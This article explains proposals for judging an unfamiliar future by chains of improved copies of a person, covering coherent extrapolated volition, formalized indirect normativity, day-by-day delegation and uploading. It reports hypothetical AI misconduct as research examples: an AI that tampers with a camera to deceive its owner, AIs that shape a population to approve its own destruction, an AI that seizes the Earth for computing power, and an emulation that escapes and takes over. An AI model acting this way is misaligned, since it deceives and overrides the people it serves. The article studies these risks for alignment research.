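# Endorsement by successively improved copies as a test of whether an outcome is good

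## What is the test, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Endorsement by successively improved copies is a proposed way to judge a future that nobody alive today could judge directly. Someone copies a person, in simulation or by prediction, and improves the copy in steps. Each version has to approve the next one as a judge. The last version then looks at the future and says whether it is good. Several related proposals come from research on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. They draw on the idea from moral philosophy that what a person should value depends on what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better.

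Suppose AI systems have settled a distant planet and filled it with minds of a new kind. These minds split in two when they are busy and merge again afterwards, sometimes with strangers. Every few weeks a council picks several thousand of them for a great merger from which nobody emerges as a separate mind, and no one protests. A present-day schoolteacher gets full access, including recordings, translations and interviews with anyone she likes. Everything she sees fits two accounts. On one, a great merger is something like a marriage, and the minds that enter it live on in a richer form. On the other, it is a mass killing, and the AI systems designed the population to be glad of it.

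Part of her difficulty could lie in the evidence. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while the owner watches through a camera. The AI may find a sequence of actions, too complicated for the owner to follow, that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera while the picture still looks fine. They look for a way to train the AI to report what it knows about such tampering. Honest reports would help the teacher, but she could know every physical fact about a merger and still not know whether it kills anyone. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about alien life, where people may need new concepts to tell whether it has moral value. The test addresses this gap in judgement but not the problem of false evidence, since a doctored recording can fool a much wiser copy too.

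Giving the teacher a veto would rule out some bad outcomes, but she could not reliably judge very unfamiliar ones. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrates the problem with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without getting him what he wants. That case is easy, because a Fred who knows where the diamond is differs very little from the real one. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want the code of a safe AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, answers to moral questions he does not know how to ask, and perhaps a better mind. He could still usefully veto some outcomes. He would not want an AI to cover solar systems with paperclips, for example, even if he had never heard of either. The teacher, likewise,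 could reject a planet full of screaming. She could not reliably judge the merging planet, because she may reject a good world for being strange or accept a bad one because everybody in it smiles.

A written list of values runs into a similar problem. The list might contain "no killing" and "freedom to leave", but someone has to decide whether a merged mind is one person or two, and whether the earlier two have died. The words had clear uses among humans but have none yet on the planet. A powerful AI can also satisfy the wording without doing what the writers intended. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A list also freezes its writers' moral opinions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) objects to locking in current values and prefers AIs whose values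 shift as they reflect on moral arguments.

The remaining candidates to judge the world are its inhabitants. They understand it far better than the teacher does, but whoever built it also shaped their opinion of it. Christiano and colleagues worry that an AI might find it much easier to make future people happy with an outcome than to produce a good one, so they want someone other than a world's inhabitants to evaluate it. An improved copy of the teacher would meet that requirement, because she could come to understand the planet without having grown up there.

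### The procedure

Call the unmodified teacher C0, the original. The copies that descend from her are C1, C2 and so on up to Cn, and the whole sequence, with the approvals that link it, is the chain. In its basic form the test runs like this:

1. Whoever runs the test proposes an improvement step, a single change that turns C0 into C1. The step may add knowledge (a course on the physiology of merging minds), speed up thought, or alter a motive, such as disgust at bodies unlike her own.
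2. C0 examines C1 and says whether C1 is a fit judge. A yes is an endorsement. After a no, the operator tries a different step or gives up.
3. C1 takes over C0's role and examines C2, and so on along the chain until Cn has an endorsement.
4. Cn studies the world and says whether it is good. This answer is the verdict.

A world passes if every link in the chain is endorsed and the verdict is favourable. It fails if the verdict is unfavourable. If some copy endorses none of the successors on offer, the chain ends and the operator has no verdict. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for a similar outcome. When a person's future wishes become too chaotic to work out, a young AI leaves the problem open and calls a programmer, or it suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way.

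Endorsing a successor is different from giving a verdict on the outcome. C0 endorses C1 based on how C1 came to be as she is, how well she handles problems whose answers C0 can check, and whether anybody has interfered with her. C0 doesn't need an opinion about merging to do this, just as a patient can choose a surgeon without an opinion about the operation. C4 might even endorse C5 while expecting her to reach a conclusion about the planet that C4 finds repugnant. If each version endorsed only successors who shared its present view of the planet, Cn would repeat the teacher's first impression and the exercise would be pointless.

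Christiano and colleagues keep the judgements separate by making each choice in their own chain local. Their chain consists of people to whom one delegates, usually slightly later versions of oneself. A person might compare a version of herself tomorrow who has eaten with one who has missed a meal, and pick the one she would trust more with the next choice. She does not try to calculate where her choice will lead in the long run. The chosen person then picks a successor, and after many rounds the final delegate has grown enough to hold opinions about the far future. Since most of these people do not exist yet, an AI has to predict what they would say.

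The important difference between their procedure and the four steps above is that each person picks a favourite from all the candidates the AI is considering, instead of answering yes or no. Picking a favourite always yields a successor, even if every candidate is poor, whereas answering no can stop the chain.

### Who approves, and when

"Each version approves the next" can mean several things. In the basic form, the approval comes in advance. C0 sees a forecast or trial copy of C1 and decides whether C1 may replace her as judge. She makes this decision with the knowledge and motives she has before the change.

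The operator could instead ask C1, afterwards, whether the step was an improvement. C1 knows what the course on merging minds contained and can say whether it taught her something or merely wore her down, but she judges it with motives that the step produced. Yudkowsky gives an example of a change that is approved both beforehand and afterwards. Fred has decided to murder Steve and says that he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to become a being who hates nobody. If someone worked out what Fred would think with less hatred in him, that Fred would be horrified at the plan. So the present Fred hopes for the change, and the changed Fred approves of it looking back. An operator could require both kinds of approval at every link. They need not agree, since a step that makes a copy more complacent might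 well be refused beforehand and approved afterwards.

A stricter rule requires C0 to endorse every later copy herself. In the basic form, ten different judges give the endorsements in a ten-step chain, whereas under this rule the teacher gives all ten. The results can differ because C0 might not trust C2 on seeing her, even if C0 trusts C1 and C1 trusts C2. The rule also limits how far the chain can go. Yudkowsky measures what he calls the distance of an extrapolated wish by how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. At short distance, she would readily agree with it. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it became obvious to her, and at long distance she would find it incomprehensible. He asks whether today's Fred would recognize the later Freds, who have learned so much and dropped so many of his people's beliefs. If C0 must approve every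 copy, the chain has to stop where she can no longer tell a fit judge from an unfit one, which may be well before any copy understands the merging planet.

All of these rules use a single chain, whose result may depend on an accident. The remaining variant samples many chains from the same original, with different lessons, companions and orders of study, and judges the world good only if most of the last copies approve it. Christiano and colleagues suggest something close to this as a defence against manipulation. In their example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement made by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible, and five years later she decides to devote her time to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to her. But she could have watched any number of other advertisements, all equally acceptable to her beforehand, and almost all the versions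 of her who did so think a world full of paperclips is pretty bad. Her decision stands out against their views, so nobody has to understand how the advertisement worked to notice that something is wrong. Christiano and colleagues call this their best guess at an approach and say that formalizing it would raise many complications. One is that somebody has to decide which chains to sample and how large a majority is enough.

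### A check on a world, or a goal for an AI

So far, the planet has existed before anyone ran the test. The builders made it for their own purposes, and the operator then ran a chain of successively improved copies to get a verdict for or against it. Used this way, the test checks something that has already been built, like a building inspection.

The same procedure can also serve as the goal of the AI that does the building. The AI then chooses its actions by predicting what the last copy would say about the results. Christiano and colleagues use their chain this way, with the AI predicting how much the final delegate likes an action. Such goals are called indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Coherent extrapolated volition is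 another such goal. According to Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an AI with this goal would do roughly what existing humans would want it to do if they knew what it knows and could think as fast, to the extent that most of them would want the same things.

The two uses have different requirements. A check needs a threshold, and any world above it passes, including a mediocre one. A goal needs degrees of approval, because the AI has to compare possible worlds and prefer the better ones. A check also needs a verdict on this particular planet, so somebody has to run or predict the whole chain in enough detail to get one. An AI with the procedure as its goal may be able to put off the verdict. Christiano and colleagues do not expect any AI to predict in detail what people in the distant future will think. They hope that an AI can keep people safe, acquire broadly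 useful resources and influence, and wait until those people have worked out what they want. The AI then needs to predict only that they would be unhappy to find themselves powerless, which is much easier.

An AI whose goal is approval searches for worlds that win approval, whatever the reason, and this puts far more strain on the procedure than an occasional inspection would. In practice, the line between using approval as a goal and using it as a check can blur. If builders know their designs will be checked and can keep submitting new ones until one passes, they are treating approval as a goal.

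### Wrong verdicts, and what "good" means

The test can produce a false pass, where it approves a bad world, or a false fail, where it rejects a good one. Both definitions depend only on whether the world is good and whether the test approves it, not on how the chain reached that result. If someone manipulates C7 into approving a good planet, the method has failed badly, but the result is not a false pass.

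The two error rates have to be judged together, since a test that rejected every world would never produce a false pass but would be useless. Which error is worse depends on what happens next. If approval lets an AI permanently remake a planet, a false pass may be irreversible, while after a false fail somebody can often try again. Yudkowsky proposes a similar asymmetry, which is to be cautious about "yes" and to listen carefully for "no". He imagines an 80% probability that humanity's unimaginably distant future selves attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons that no one alive can follow. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the same reasoning, an operator might let a single remote copy block the merging planet, but require much more than that copy's approval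 before building another. Such a rule accepts more false fails to get fewer false passes. It suits a choice between acting and waiting, but is less suitable when waiting is itself dangerous.

Whether a pass is false depends on what "good" means. It could mean good by the teacher's idealized values, which are what she would value after a specified process of learning and reflection, rather than her current opinions. Or it could mean good regardless of what anyone thinks, just as a proof can be valid even if every reader rejects it. Philosophers disagree about whether anything is good in this second, stronger sense.

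The same verdict can be right in one sense and wrong in the other. Suppose the teacher cares only about beings with human bodies, and no amount of learning would change this. Her chain runs without error, and Cn approves a planet where millions of merging minds suffer so that a few humans can live in comfort. The pass is correct by the teacher's idealized values. But if suffering is bad whatever anyone thinks, it is a false pass, and running her chain more carefully would not have prevented it.

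The sense that refers to the teacher's own values can also make the test circular. If we define her idealized values as whatever Cn, at the end of this chain, approves, then a chain that ran as planned could not give a wrong verdict. Its approval would not be evidence that the world is good by her values, because the approval would be what made it good. The only possible errors would be breakdowns in running the chain, such as an inaccurate simulation. For the chain to test anything, her idealized values need a standard that this chain could fail to meet. That standard might be what most of her possible chains would settle on, or what she would conclude after much longer reflection with nobody steering her.

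## What procedures have been proposed?

Four proposals from 2004 to 2025 come close to this test, but none has all of its parts. Only the 2021 proposal has each version of a person choose the next. The others rely mostly on predicting where a person or a society would end up, and give less detail about who approves the changes along the way.

### Coherent extrapolated volition (2004)

The oldest procedure is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed as the first goal of a very powerful AI. It starts from everyone alive instead of one person. The AI models each person's mind in as much detail as it needs and estimates roughly how that mind would change under upgrades such as new knowledge, a year of thinking, or fifty years of growing up. It does not perform these upgrades on anyone.

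Four conditions determine which upgrades count. People should know more, which for the schoolteacher would include how a great merger works. They should think faster. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would use three ropes and a teddy bear after another week's thought. For him, "faster" also includes smarter, as long as the change straightforwardly extends mental processes the person already has. People should also be closer to the people they wish they were, as Fred is once his hatred has gone. And they should have grown up farther together. Otherwise the AI would predict someone who made all her decisions alone in a padded cell, and it would miss whatever kindness people learn from one another.

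The original person has some say in how the AI extrapolates her wishes. Before the AI works out what Fred wants, it works out whether he wants a given desire to count, so a person who is ashamed of her contempt for strangers could keep it out of the extrapolation. It is harder to let her decide what counts as wiser. The AI has only people's own judgements of wisdom to go on, and it can't ask what the teacher would call wisdom if she were wiser, because that question already requires a definition of wisdom. Yudkowsky thinks the AI can proceed in rounds. It first works out which definition of wisdom the teacher would choose if she knew more and thought faster. Then it predicts a teacher who is wiser by that definition, works out which definition she would choose for the next round, and tracks how far it has moved from the real teacher. This is the closest his proposal comes to a chain, since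 each copy sets the standard for the next, but she never sees the next copy or gets a chance to refuse it.

Yudkowsky describes such a prediction by its distance from the present person and by two other rough quantities, spread and muddle. Spread measures how unpredictable the person's wish is. If the AI can predict only that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, your wish has spread, whether the cause is quantum randomness, missing facts or difficulty of computation. Muddle measures how much the wish contradicts itself, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain indignantly if you didn't. On the merging planet, the prediction would have spread if half of the predicted teachers welcomed the mergers and half abhorred them, and muddle if a single predicted teacher would be equally outraged whether the mergers stopped or went on.

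Improving a person does not reliably reduce spread, the unpredictability of what she would choose. Someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were nicer. But if someone hasn't decided what kind of person to become, millions of her other choices may depend on that decision, and extrapolating her wish to be better then makes her less predictable.

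The AI next looks for wishes on which people's extrapolated selves agree. It weighs preferences by more than the number of people who hold them, so a strong and consistent preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a minor, muddled preference of 60%. If the wishes conflict, Yudkowsky would let the AI search a little. It could extrapolate further until people's medium-distance wishes agree and their long-distance selves have no objection, or it could try a different order of evaluation. If that fails, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in this sense, and stop.

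Yudkowsky's proposal mainly produces a decision about what to run next. He calls it an initial dynamic, meaning a starting procedure that finds out which procedure humanity would like to replace it with. In the meantime, he hopes for something like emergency first aid. He starts from humanity as a whole so that the first procedure can be replaced. A collective procedure can decide to give every person a separate wish, but separate wishes can't rewrite the rules that divide them, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever. Extrapolated humanity might therefore never rate the merging planet, and might instead decide who should.

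### The last judge

Yudkowsky considers whether programmers who have built such a system should inspect a prediction of the result before letting the AI act irrevocably. He imagines the Americans of 1800 inspecting the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad to find slavery gone, but he thinks most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea, given where it led. He thinks something in any good future will horrify us, because the future will have improved on us. An inspection by present-day people is therefore liable to produce false fails, rejecting outcomes that are good.

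He considers giving the job to a Last Judge, a person the programmers choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or veto it. This reverses the roles of the basic test, since improved humanity chooses first and an unimproved person can veto the choice. The Last Judge is therefore in much the same position as the schoolteacher.

Yudkowsky gives an example of a case the judge might face. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human. An AI that extrapolated only each infant's own psychology might turn the infant into a kind of super-infant. Suppose extrapolated humanity decides that this is the infant's right. The judge sees bereft parents weeping, reads sage justifications from moral philosophers, and must decide whether this is a reason to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this outcome, but he admits that if he wrote down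 ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

Yudkowsky limits the check to one bit, approval or refusal, so that no one can use it to take power. He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely didn't want to ruin the future, and then follows that advice himself. He would let them refuse a result, but would warn them sternly against checking that humanity had turned to Islam. He permits refusal because it only stops the process, but not amending the result, because he thinks whoever could do that would be taking over the world.

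Programmers can also steer the future by rejecting procedures, if they reject enough of them. If they reject two and run a third, they have in effect picked one of three, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. He would tolerate that, but he thinks programmers should be extremely reluctant to go as far as picking one of sixteen, which would be four bits.

Yudkowsky is not sure that a Last Judge is necessary. He expects a developed theory of safe AI to settle how much checking is enough, and says that setting up a judge safely would not be trivial. Yet when a questioner worries that the extrapolation might permit coercion, he grants that it could in theory do arbitrarily awful things, but replies that the judge has to approve first. If the judge is the main protection against the test approving a bad outcome, then safety depends heavily on one ordinary person's view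 of a very unfamiliar world, which is the difficulty extrapolation was meant to avoid.

### One person and an unlimited computer (2012)

An AI can't pursue a goal that nobody has defined, and "what she would want if she knew more" is a long way from a definition. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to supply one, borrowing the name of the approach from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He replaces humanity with a single person and her hypothetical wishes with the output of a mathematically specified process:

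1. Someone records data about a person's brain. The model of her is whatever a brute-force search for an explanation of these data would find.
2. Inside the process, this modelled person has a computer of unlimited power and a very long time to think.
3. She eventually outputs a number.
4. The AI in the real world acts so as to make that number as high as it can.

The AI only needs to form reasonable beliefs about what the result of the computation would be, so nobody has to carry out the search or run the model. A computation can have a definite result that nobody has calculated, just as pi has a definite digit in the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal place.

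The AI can affect the number, even though the process and therefore its output are fixed, because the modelled person can use the unlimited computer to simulate universes like ours, find the Earth with the AI on it, and see what the AI does there. She can return a high number if it treats people well and a low one if it kills them. This gives the AI a reason to act as she would like, although no signal passes between them. She can also make detailed demands, such as returning a high number only if the AI replaces itself with one of a different design.

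The person has to invent the improvement steps and endorsements herself, because the definition contains none. She would probably begin by making herself a pleasant place to live and finding some company, either by copying herself or by reconstructing people from simulated Earths. She could then make a slightly cleverer copy, question it for a year and decide whether to trust it with the next stage. If she is careful, she might set up the entire basic test inside the process this way. Otherwise she might never get to the question, since the machine can supply any friend or entertainment she can think of and she could easily keep putting it off. She also has to organize her new society, and keep its values and her own from drifting, before there is anybody to help her.

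The surroundings could change her mind too. Nobody in real life has an infinitely powerful computer, so she will soon realize that she is part of a hypothetical. The set-up, rather than any moral argument, might then lead her to decide that people in hypotheticals matter more than she used to think.

The AI might also be unable to guess her number well enough. People can be fairly confident, without simulating her, that she would give a low score to an AI that tortured human beings, and an AI that reasons as well as people do should be able to reach the same conclusion. But suppose the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and the process began by searching for the data that match. The number would be the same, and people would still expect torture to score badly because they know that the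 data came from a human being. An AI that knew only the formula could not work this out. So even with the full data, some of people's confidence in the definition may come from what they know about its origin. The AI would have to learn about that origin from the world, perhaps by watching people or asking them, and see that it bears on the formula. Until it did, it might conclude only that more computing power would help, and take the Earth apart to get it.

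Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, the proposal was the first precise goal that would not have obviously terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats. He did not regard it as an adequate way to control an AI.

### Delegation, one day at a time (2021)

Christiano and colleagues also propose deferring to someone wiser, but outside the closed process. Their delegates are mostly people who could really exist. Each action the AI is considering leads to a possible world, and most of these worlds contain people to whom the teacher could delegate.

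1. The teacher questions the AI about the candidates, such as herself tomorrow if it locks the door tonight and herself tomorrow if it doesn't, and picks one. This is H1, who corresponds to C1 in the chain.
2. The AI predicts whom H1 would pick from the same set of worlds. That person is H2, who picks H3, and so on.
3. After a great many rounds, the AI predicts how much the final delegate would like each action open to it now, and chooses accordingly.

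The teacher can name someone other than a future self if she is about to die or thinks a friend would decide more wisely. She can even name a machine.

The scheme assumes that the AI answers honestly, but only about matters the teacher can already understand. Suppose Bob says that the capital of France is Paris. The teacher assumes that he once learned this and is telling the truth. If someone has replaced part of his brain with a machine that works out the answer and makes him say it, the AI must not tell her that he learned it at school. Now suppose someone asks Bob for a random number and he says seven. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it was random" as an answer, even if tiny machines had nudged his neurons, because the teacher had no explanation of the seven for the machines to contradict. So when she decides whether to endorse H1, she can consider whether H1 is alive, has eaten,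 and thinks with an ordinary brain, but not an influence for which she has no concept. The proposed defence against such influences is to average over many possible selves.

Even questions this simple can take a chain of delegates a long way. If a machine assembles a strawberry atom by atom, people may be unable to agree on whether it is really a strawberry. They can much more easily establish that a berry grew on a plant, that the plant grew from another plant's seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. Christiano and colleagues hope to recognize sound human reflection in a similar way. The teacher probably wouldn't understand much about the ten-thousandth delegate if they met, but each delegate can ask whether the next one developed from her in a way she understands.

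The three steps describe a world without chance. In reality the AI can offer only probabilities, so a delegate chooses among probability distributions over people. If $H_t$ is the distribution at round $t$, then the next one is

$$H_{t+1} = \arg\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim H_t}\left[u_h(D)\right]$$

where $D$ runs over the distributions on offer and $u_h(D)$ is how much delegate $h$ would like to hand over to someone drawn from $D$. The AI picks whichever distribution a random member of the current group would rate highest on average. Averages need a common scale, however. If a reckless version of the teacher expresses her preferences in thousands and a cautious version in single digits, the reckless one will decide nearly everything. Christiano and colleagues say that such questions of aggregation are not straightforward, but they expect them to have answers.

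A delegate later in the chain may also find that all her options are bad, perhaps because the AI has no way to get her food for the night, and wish it had acted differently a week earlier. The AI needs to take her complaint into account now, while it can still do something about it, but the procedure as it stands only has her choose whom to trust next.

Christiano and colleagues list four assumptions that the scheme depends on:

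- An AI can keep humans safe and fairly happy without much trouble while it acquires influence and keeps their options open.
- People can accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for humans to work out what is good, and until then provide the basics by present moral standards.
- The AI can reason about what humans want, and what they will say later, at least as well as the report itself does.
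- The humans in the chain are basically reasonable and can follow reasoning of the same difficulty.

These are substantial conditions. If an AI could keep up with hostile rivals only by endangering people, there might be no safe delegates left to consult. An AI that waits for humans to decide would not have built the merging planet, or at least not yet.

If each delegate makes a small error, the process could still go badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider this risk reasonable and essentially inevitable, because people already take it in ordinary life. Their daily choices affect who they will be tomorrow, and any hope they have of reaching good conclusions depends on the same "bucket brigade", in which each self passes the job on to the next. The AI learns what kind of tomorrow a person wants and helps bring it about, and she can remain as cautious about changing herself as she was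 before.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the chain adds a new danger to human life. It does not show that either process ends well, which Christiano and colleagues say is not at all clear. The two processes also differ, because nobody in ordinary life searches through thousands of possible selves for the one they would most like to be tomorrow. A teacher who wakes up slightly different may overlook a fault in her new self, but if she picks her favourite from thousands, she is more likely to end up with someone whose faults are exactly the kind she overlooks. Christiano and colleagues touch on this in a footnote and suggest delegating to a range of people when the person one would pick is unusually likely to choose badly.

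The 2021 proposal is a sketch meant to show that honest answers to simple questions might be enough to give a powerful AI an acceptable goal. In the 2012 version, the AI reasons about a person in surroundings where nobody has ever lived, and it may never find out whether it guessed correctly. The 2021 delegates mostly live through ordinary days, and part of the chain may really take place, so the AI can wait and see what people decide. This version doesn't need a mathematical model of a brain, but the AI has to be honest about the people it predicts. The delegates also live in a world full of people and AIs with an interest in changing their minds, whereas the modelled person of 2012 meets nobody she hasn't created or reconstructed herself.

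### An emulation that stays loyal (2025)

A copy can speak for the original only if it still cares about what she cared about. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 post, discusses this condition. Suppose someone scans the teacher's brain and runs a faster digital copy of it, called an emulation. The author argues that this shows a more intelligent agent can in principle share the aims of a less intelligent one. If the teacher forced the emulation to work constantly for nothing, it might turn on her and could try to escape and take over her life, which it remembers as its own. The author would not treat an emulation that way, and expects that their own emulation would feel a strong sentimental attachment to the original. One person's forecast of their own feelings is weak evidence, though it does concern an emulated mind, which is the relevant kind.

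The post distinguishes claims of different strength. Weak upload sufficiency is the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. For example, if the emulation became the most powerful agent in the world, it would protect her from danger. Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that near-perfect alignment is possible, even to the point where the emulation acts only on desires the original had before the upload and gives itself no special weight. The author is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one is approximately true of some people.

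Many desires refer to the person who has them, which is an obstacle to the strong claim. The author wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and would not be content just knowing that someone had solved them. An emulation can inherit such a wish only if the wish applies to the emulation, and some people's values may not survive the transfer.

Two matching claims concern whether emulation is necessary. Weak upload necessity is the claim that in practice it is very difficult to make a smarter agent that is aligned with a typical person unless it is built around an emulation of her. Strong upload necessity is the claim that perfect alignment is impossible any other way. The post applies the weak claim to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method by which an AI learns what a person wants by observing and interacting with her. Although the AI need not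 know how she bends her wrist when she flosses, it might have to model her in more and more detail to predict her preferences in every kind of task, until the model was a full emulation.

Parents and friends seem to be counterexamples, because they care about people they are not copies of. The author replies that parents partly achieve alignment by pressing their own values on their children, and that both parents and friends have detailed mental models of the people they love. The author concedes that an emulation of a like-minded friend might serve a completely selfless person just as well. These arguments are not a proof, and the necessity claims depend heavily on the author never having seen another convincing plan.

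The "more steps" of the title are for people who have no brain scanner. A program would learn to imitate a person from her behaviour, and perhaps from recordings of her brain, and would act on its best guess about her interests while it improved that guess. It has to take into account that it is unfinished and accept correction, or it might kill her before it is finished. Each step brings the program closer to the original person, whereas the steps in the basic test lead from the original person towards somebody who can understand a merging planet.

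The author is much less confident about that second journey. After a single upload, the emulation would tend to drift away from the teacher's state of mind. It would have to keep studying her just to know what she wants, and the author suspects that strong loyalty usually decays over time into the weak kind, or something worse. An emulation that ran 10,000 times faster than everything around it might also go insane. The emulation could safely write software tools whose workings it understood, but to keep up with other AI systems it would probably also have to become more rational, which the author regards as an unsolved problem. If a successor turns against the original, the author considers that a failure the emulation did not intend. The emulation therefore has a motive to examine each successor carefully, but nothing in the plan ensures that it can.

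A loyal upload would look after the teacher and carry on with her projects. But it would not necessarily be able to tell whether a great merger is a marriage or a mass killing, because at the moment of upload it would know no more about merging than she does. It would be a promising C1 for the test.

### Differences between the four

The proposals can be combined. An emulation could serve as the first delegate, and a Last Judge could inspect whatever the final delegate recommends. The proposals differ most in how they treat endorsement.

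| Proposal | Who improves | Who approves the changes | Who judges | Is anyone simulated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition (2004) | Everyone now alive, in prediction | People's own wishes settle what counts, but no copy approves the next | Extrapolated humanity, with a possible veto by an unimproved Last Judge | The AI models minds, if possible without creating sentient ones |
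| Formalized indirect normativity (2012) | One modelled person, by any means she devises | Nobody, unless she arranges it | The modelled person, by outputting a number | The definition includes a simulated person, though the AI may only reason about her |
| Delegation (2021) | A series of delegates, usually future selves | Each delegate picks the next | The final delegate, who rates the AI's possible actions | The AI predicts the delegates, and some of them may later exist |
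| Uploading (2025) | A digital copy of one person | No formal approval, but the emulation has a motive to vet its successors | The emulation, through what it does | Yes, the emulation runs |

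## Why would an improved copy's approval be evidence that a world is good?

All four proposals give weight to what an improved person would say, but the reason for doing so depends on which of the two senses of "good" is meant. On the ideal-advisor answer, what is good for a person is good because an idealized version of her would want it for her. On the detector answer, goodness doesn't depend on anyone's wants, and an improved copy is better than the original at recognizing it. The copy can still be wrong however much it is improved, just as a highly trained doctor can misread an X-ray. The two answers need different support, and an objection that is serious for one is often minor for the other.

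### What an idealized self would want

People's desires change as they learn more, and the changes usually look like improvements. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty man who stops wanting a drink when he learns that the glass holds poison. Another man wants to see somebody hanged until he learns that the person is the defence attorney. One might generalize from such cases that something is good for a person if she would want it once she knew all the relevant facts. crazy88 (a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong) and a co-author trace this idea to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick in 1874.

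The idea needs several repairs, which Shemmer (2011) goes through in order in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. The simplest version is that something is good for me if and only if I desire it. This fails when I want a strong drug and don't know what it will do to me. The next version counts only what I would desire if I had full information about the thing and its consequences. But I might not understand the information, or might not know what it is like to live through the alternatives. A further version gives me the ability to understand the information, experience of every life open to me, and sound reasoning about means and ends.

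The improved copy, whose desires count, is by now very different from the person whose good is in question. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self's wish to spend the day on a hard mathematical problem has little to do with a good life for the labourer. crazy88 and their co-author give a smaller example of the same problem. A woman who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self doesn't want to because she already knows.

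Peter Railton's solution is to ask the idealized self for advice. On his account, a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. Rosati (1995) calls accounts of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. In them, a person's informed self considers all her possible lives and picks one for her actual self to pursue.

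An operator who accepts this answer has to be careful what he asks the last copy. Suppose Cn has tried merging and loves it. If he asks whether she would like to live on the planet, he learns only about her own tastes. To apply Railton's test, he has to ask what she would want C0 to want, given what C0 is like. She might well answer that the planet is wonderful but C0 should stay away from it.

A world can also be good for the teacher without being a good world. *Facts and Values* (Railton 2003, first published in 1986) is about what a person's good consists in, and leaves moral value aside. The merging planet could give the teacher a splendid life while it treated its own inhabitants horribly. To conclude that the planet is good because it is good for her, the operator needs either an idealized teacher who cares about everyone there or a further theory about how to combine what is good for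 each of them.

Other accounts in this family cover more than a person's own good. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Lewis counts something of the right kind as a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. People can value justice among strangers, so this definition could cover whole worlds. Lewis also asks which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. If "we" means everyone, one schoolteacher's chain of improved copies is at best a sample of the people whose dispositions count.

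Smith starts from three claims that each look plausible but together look inconsistent: moral judgements express beliefs, anyone who makes one has some motive to act on it, and motives consist partly of desires. Beliefs don't normally come with desires. An account based on idealized desire may help reconcile the claims. If the teacher's belief that mergers are wrong is a belief about what she would want after thinking more clearly, it would be odd for her to hold it and feel no motivation to act on it. This connection between value and motivation is a large part of the appeal of ideal-advisor accounts, and several objections to them concern whether it still holds once the desires are idealized.

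### The copy as a detector

On the detector answer, approval works like a positive result in a medical test. How much it shows depends on how often the test is wrong and on how common good worlds are to begin with. If $G$ means that a world is good, $B$ that it is bad and $A$ that the last copy approves it, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(G \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(A \mid G)\,P(G) + P(A \mid B)\,P(B)}$$

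If 1% of 100,000 candidate worlds are good, and an improved copy approves 90% of the good worlds and 5% of the bad ones, it approves 900 good worlds and 4,950 bad ones. The probability that an approved world is good is then 900 in 5,850, or about 15%. Most of the approved worlds are bad, even though the copy judges 90% of good worlds and 95% of bad worlds correctly. If it approves only 0.1% of the bad worlds, 99 of them pass, and the probability rises to 900 in 999, or about 90%.

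Almost all of that improvement comes from cutting false passes. If the chain with the 5% false-pass rate never rejected a good world, its approval would still mean only a 17% chance that the world was good. Its rejections are far more informative, because only 100 of the 94,150 worlds it rejects are good, or about 0.1%. Even this mediocre chain would be useful for rejecting worlds, which fits Yudkowsky's advice to be more cautious about "yes" than about "no".

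The 1% share of good designs matters just as much. If half the designs submitted by careful builders are good, then with the same 5% rate of false passes, approvals will be right about 95% of the time. If the designs come from an AI that searched for ones that would be approved, they could be much worse than a random sample.

A false-pass rate like 0.1% requires the copies' opinions to depend on whatever makes worlds good. A course on merging minds helps the teacher judge mergers if her way of weighing the facts is already roughly right, but otherwise it may only make her more confident. It is fairly clear why study helps in arithmetic, since a wrong method sooner or later contradicts something the student can check by counting. It is less clear why reflection would bring anyone closer to independent facts about value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that people who believe in such facts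 have basically no answer to this. They could fairly reply that the question may be too hard for anyone to have answered yet, but that gives an operator no reason to put the false-pass rate at 0.1% instead of 50%.

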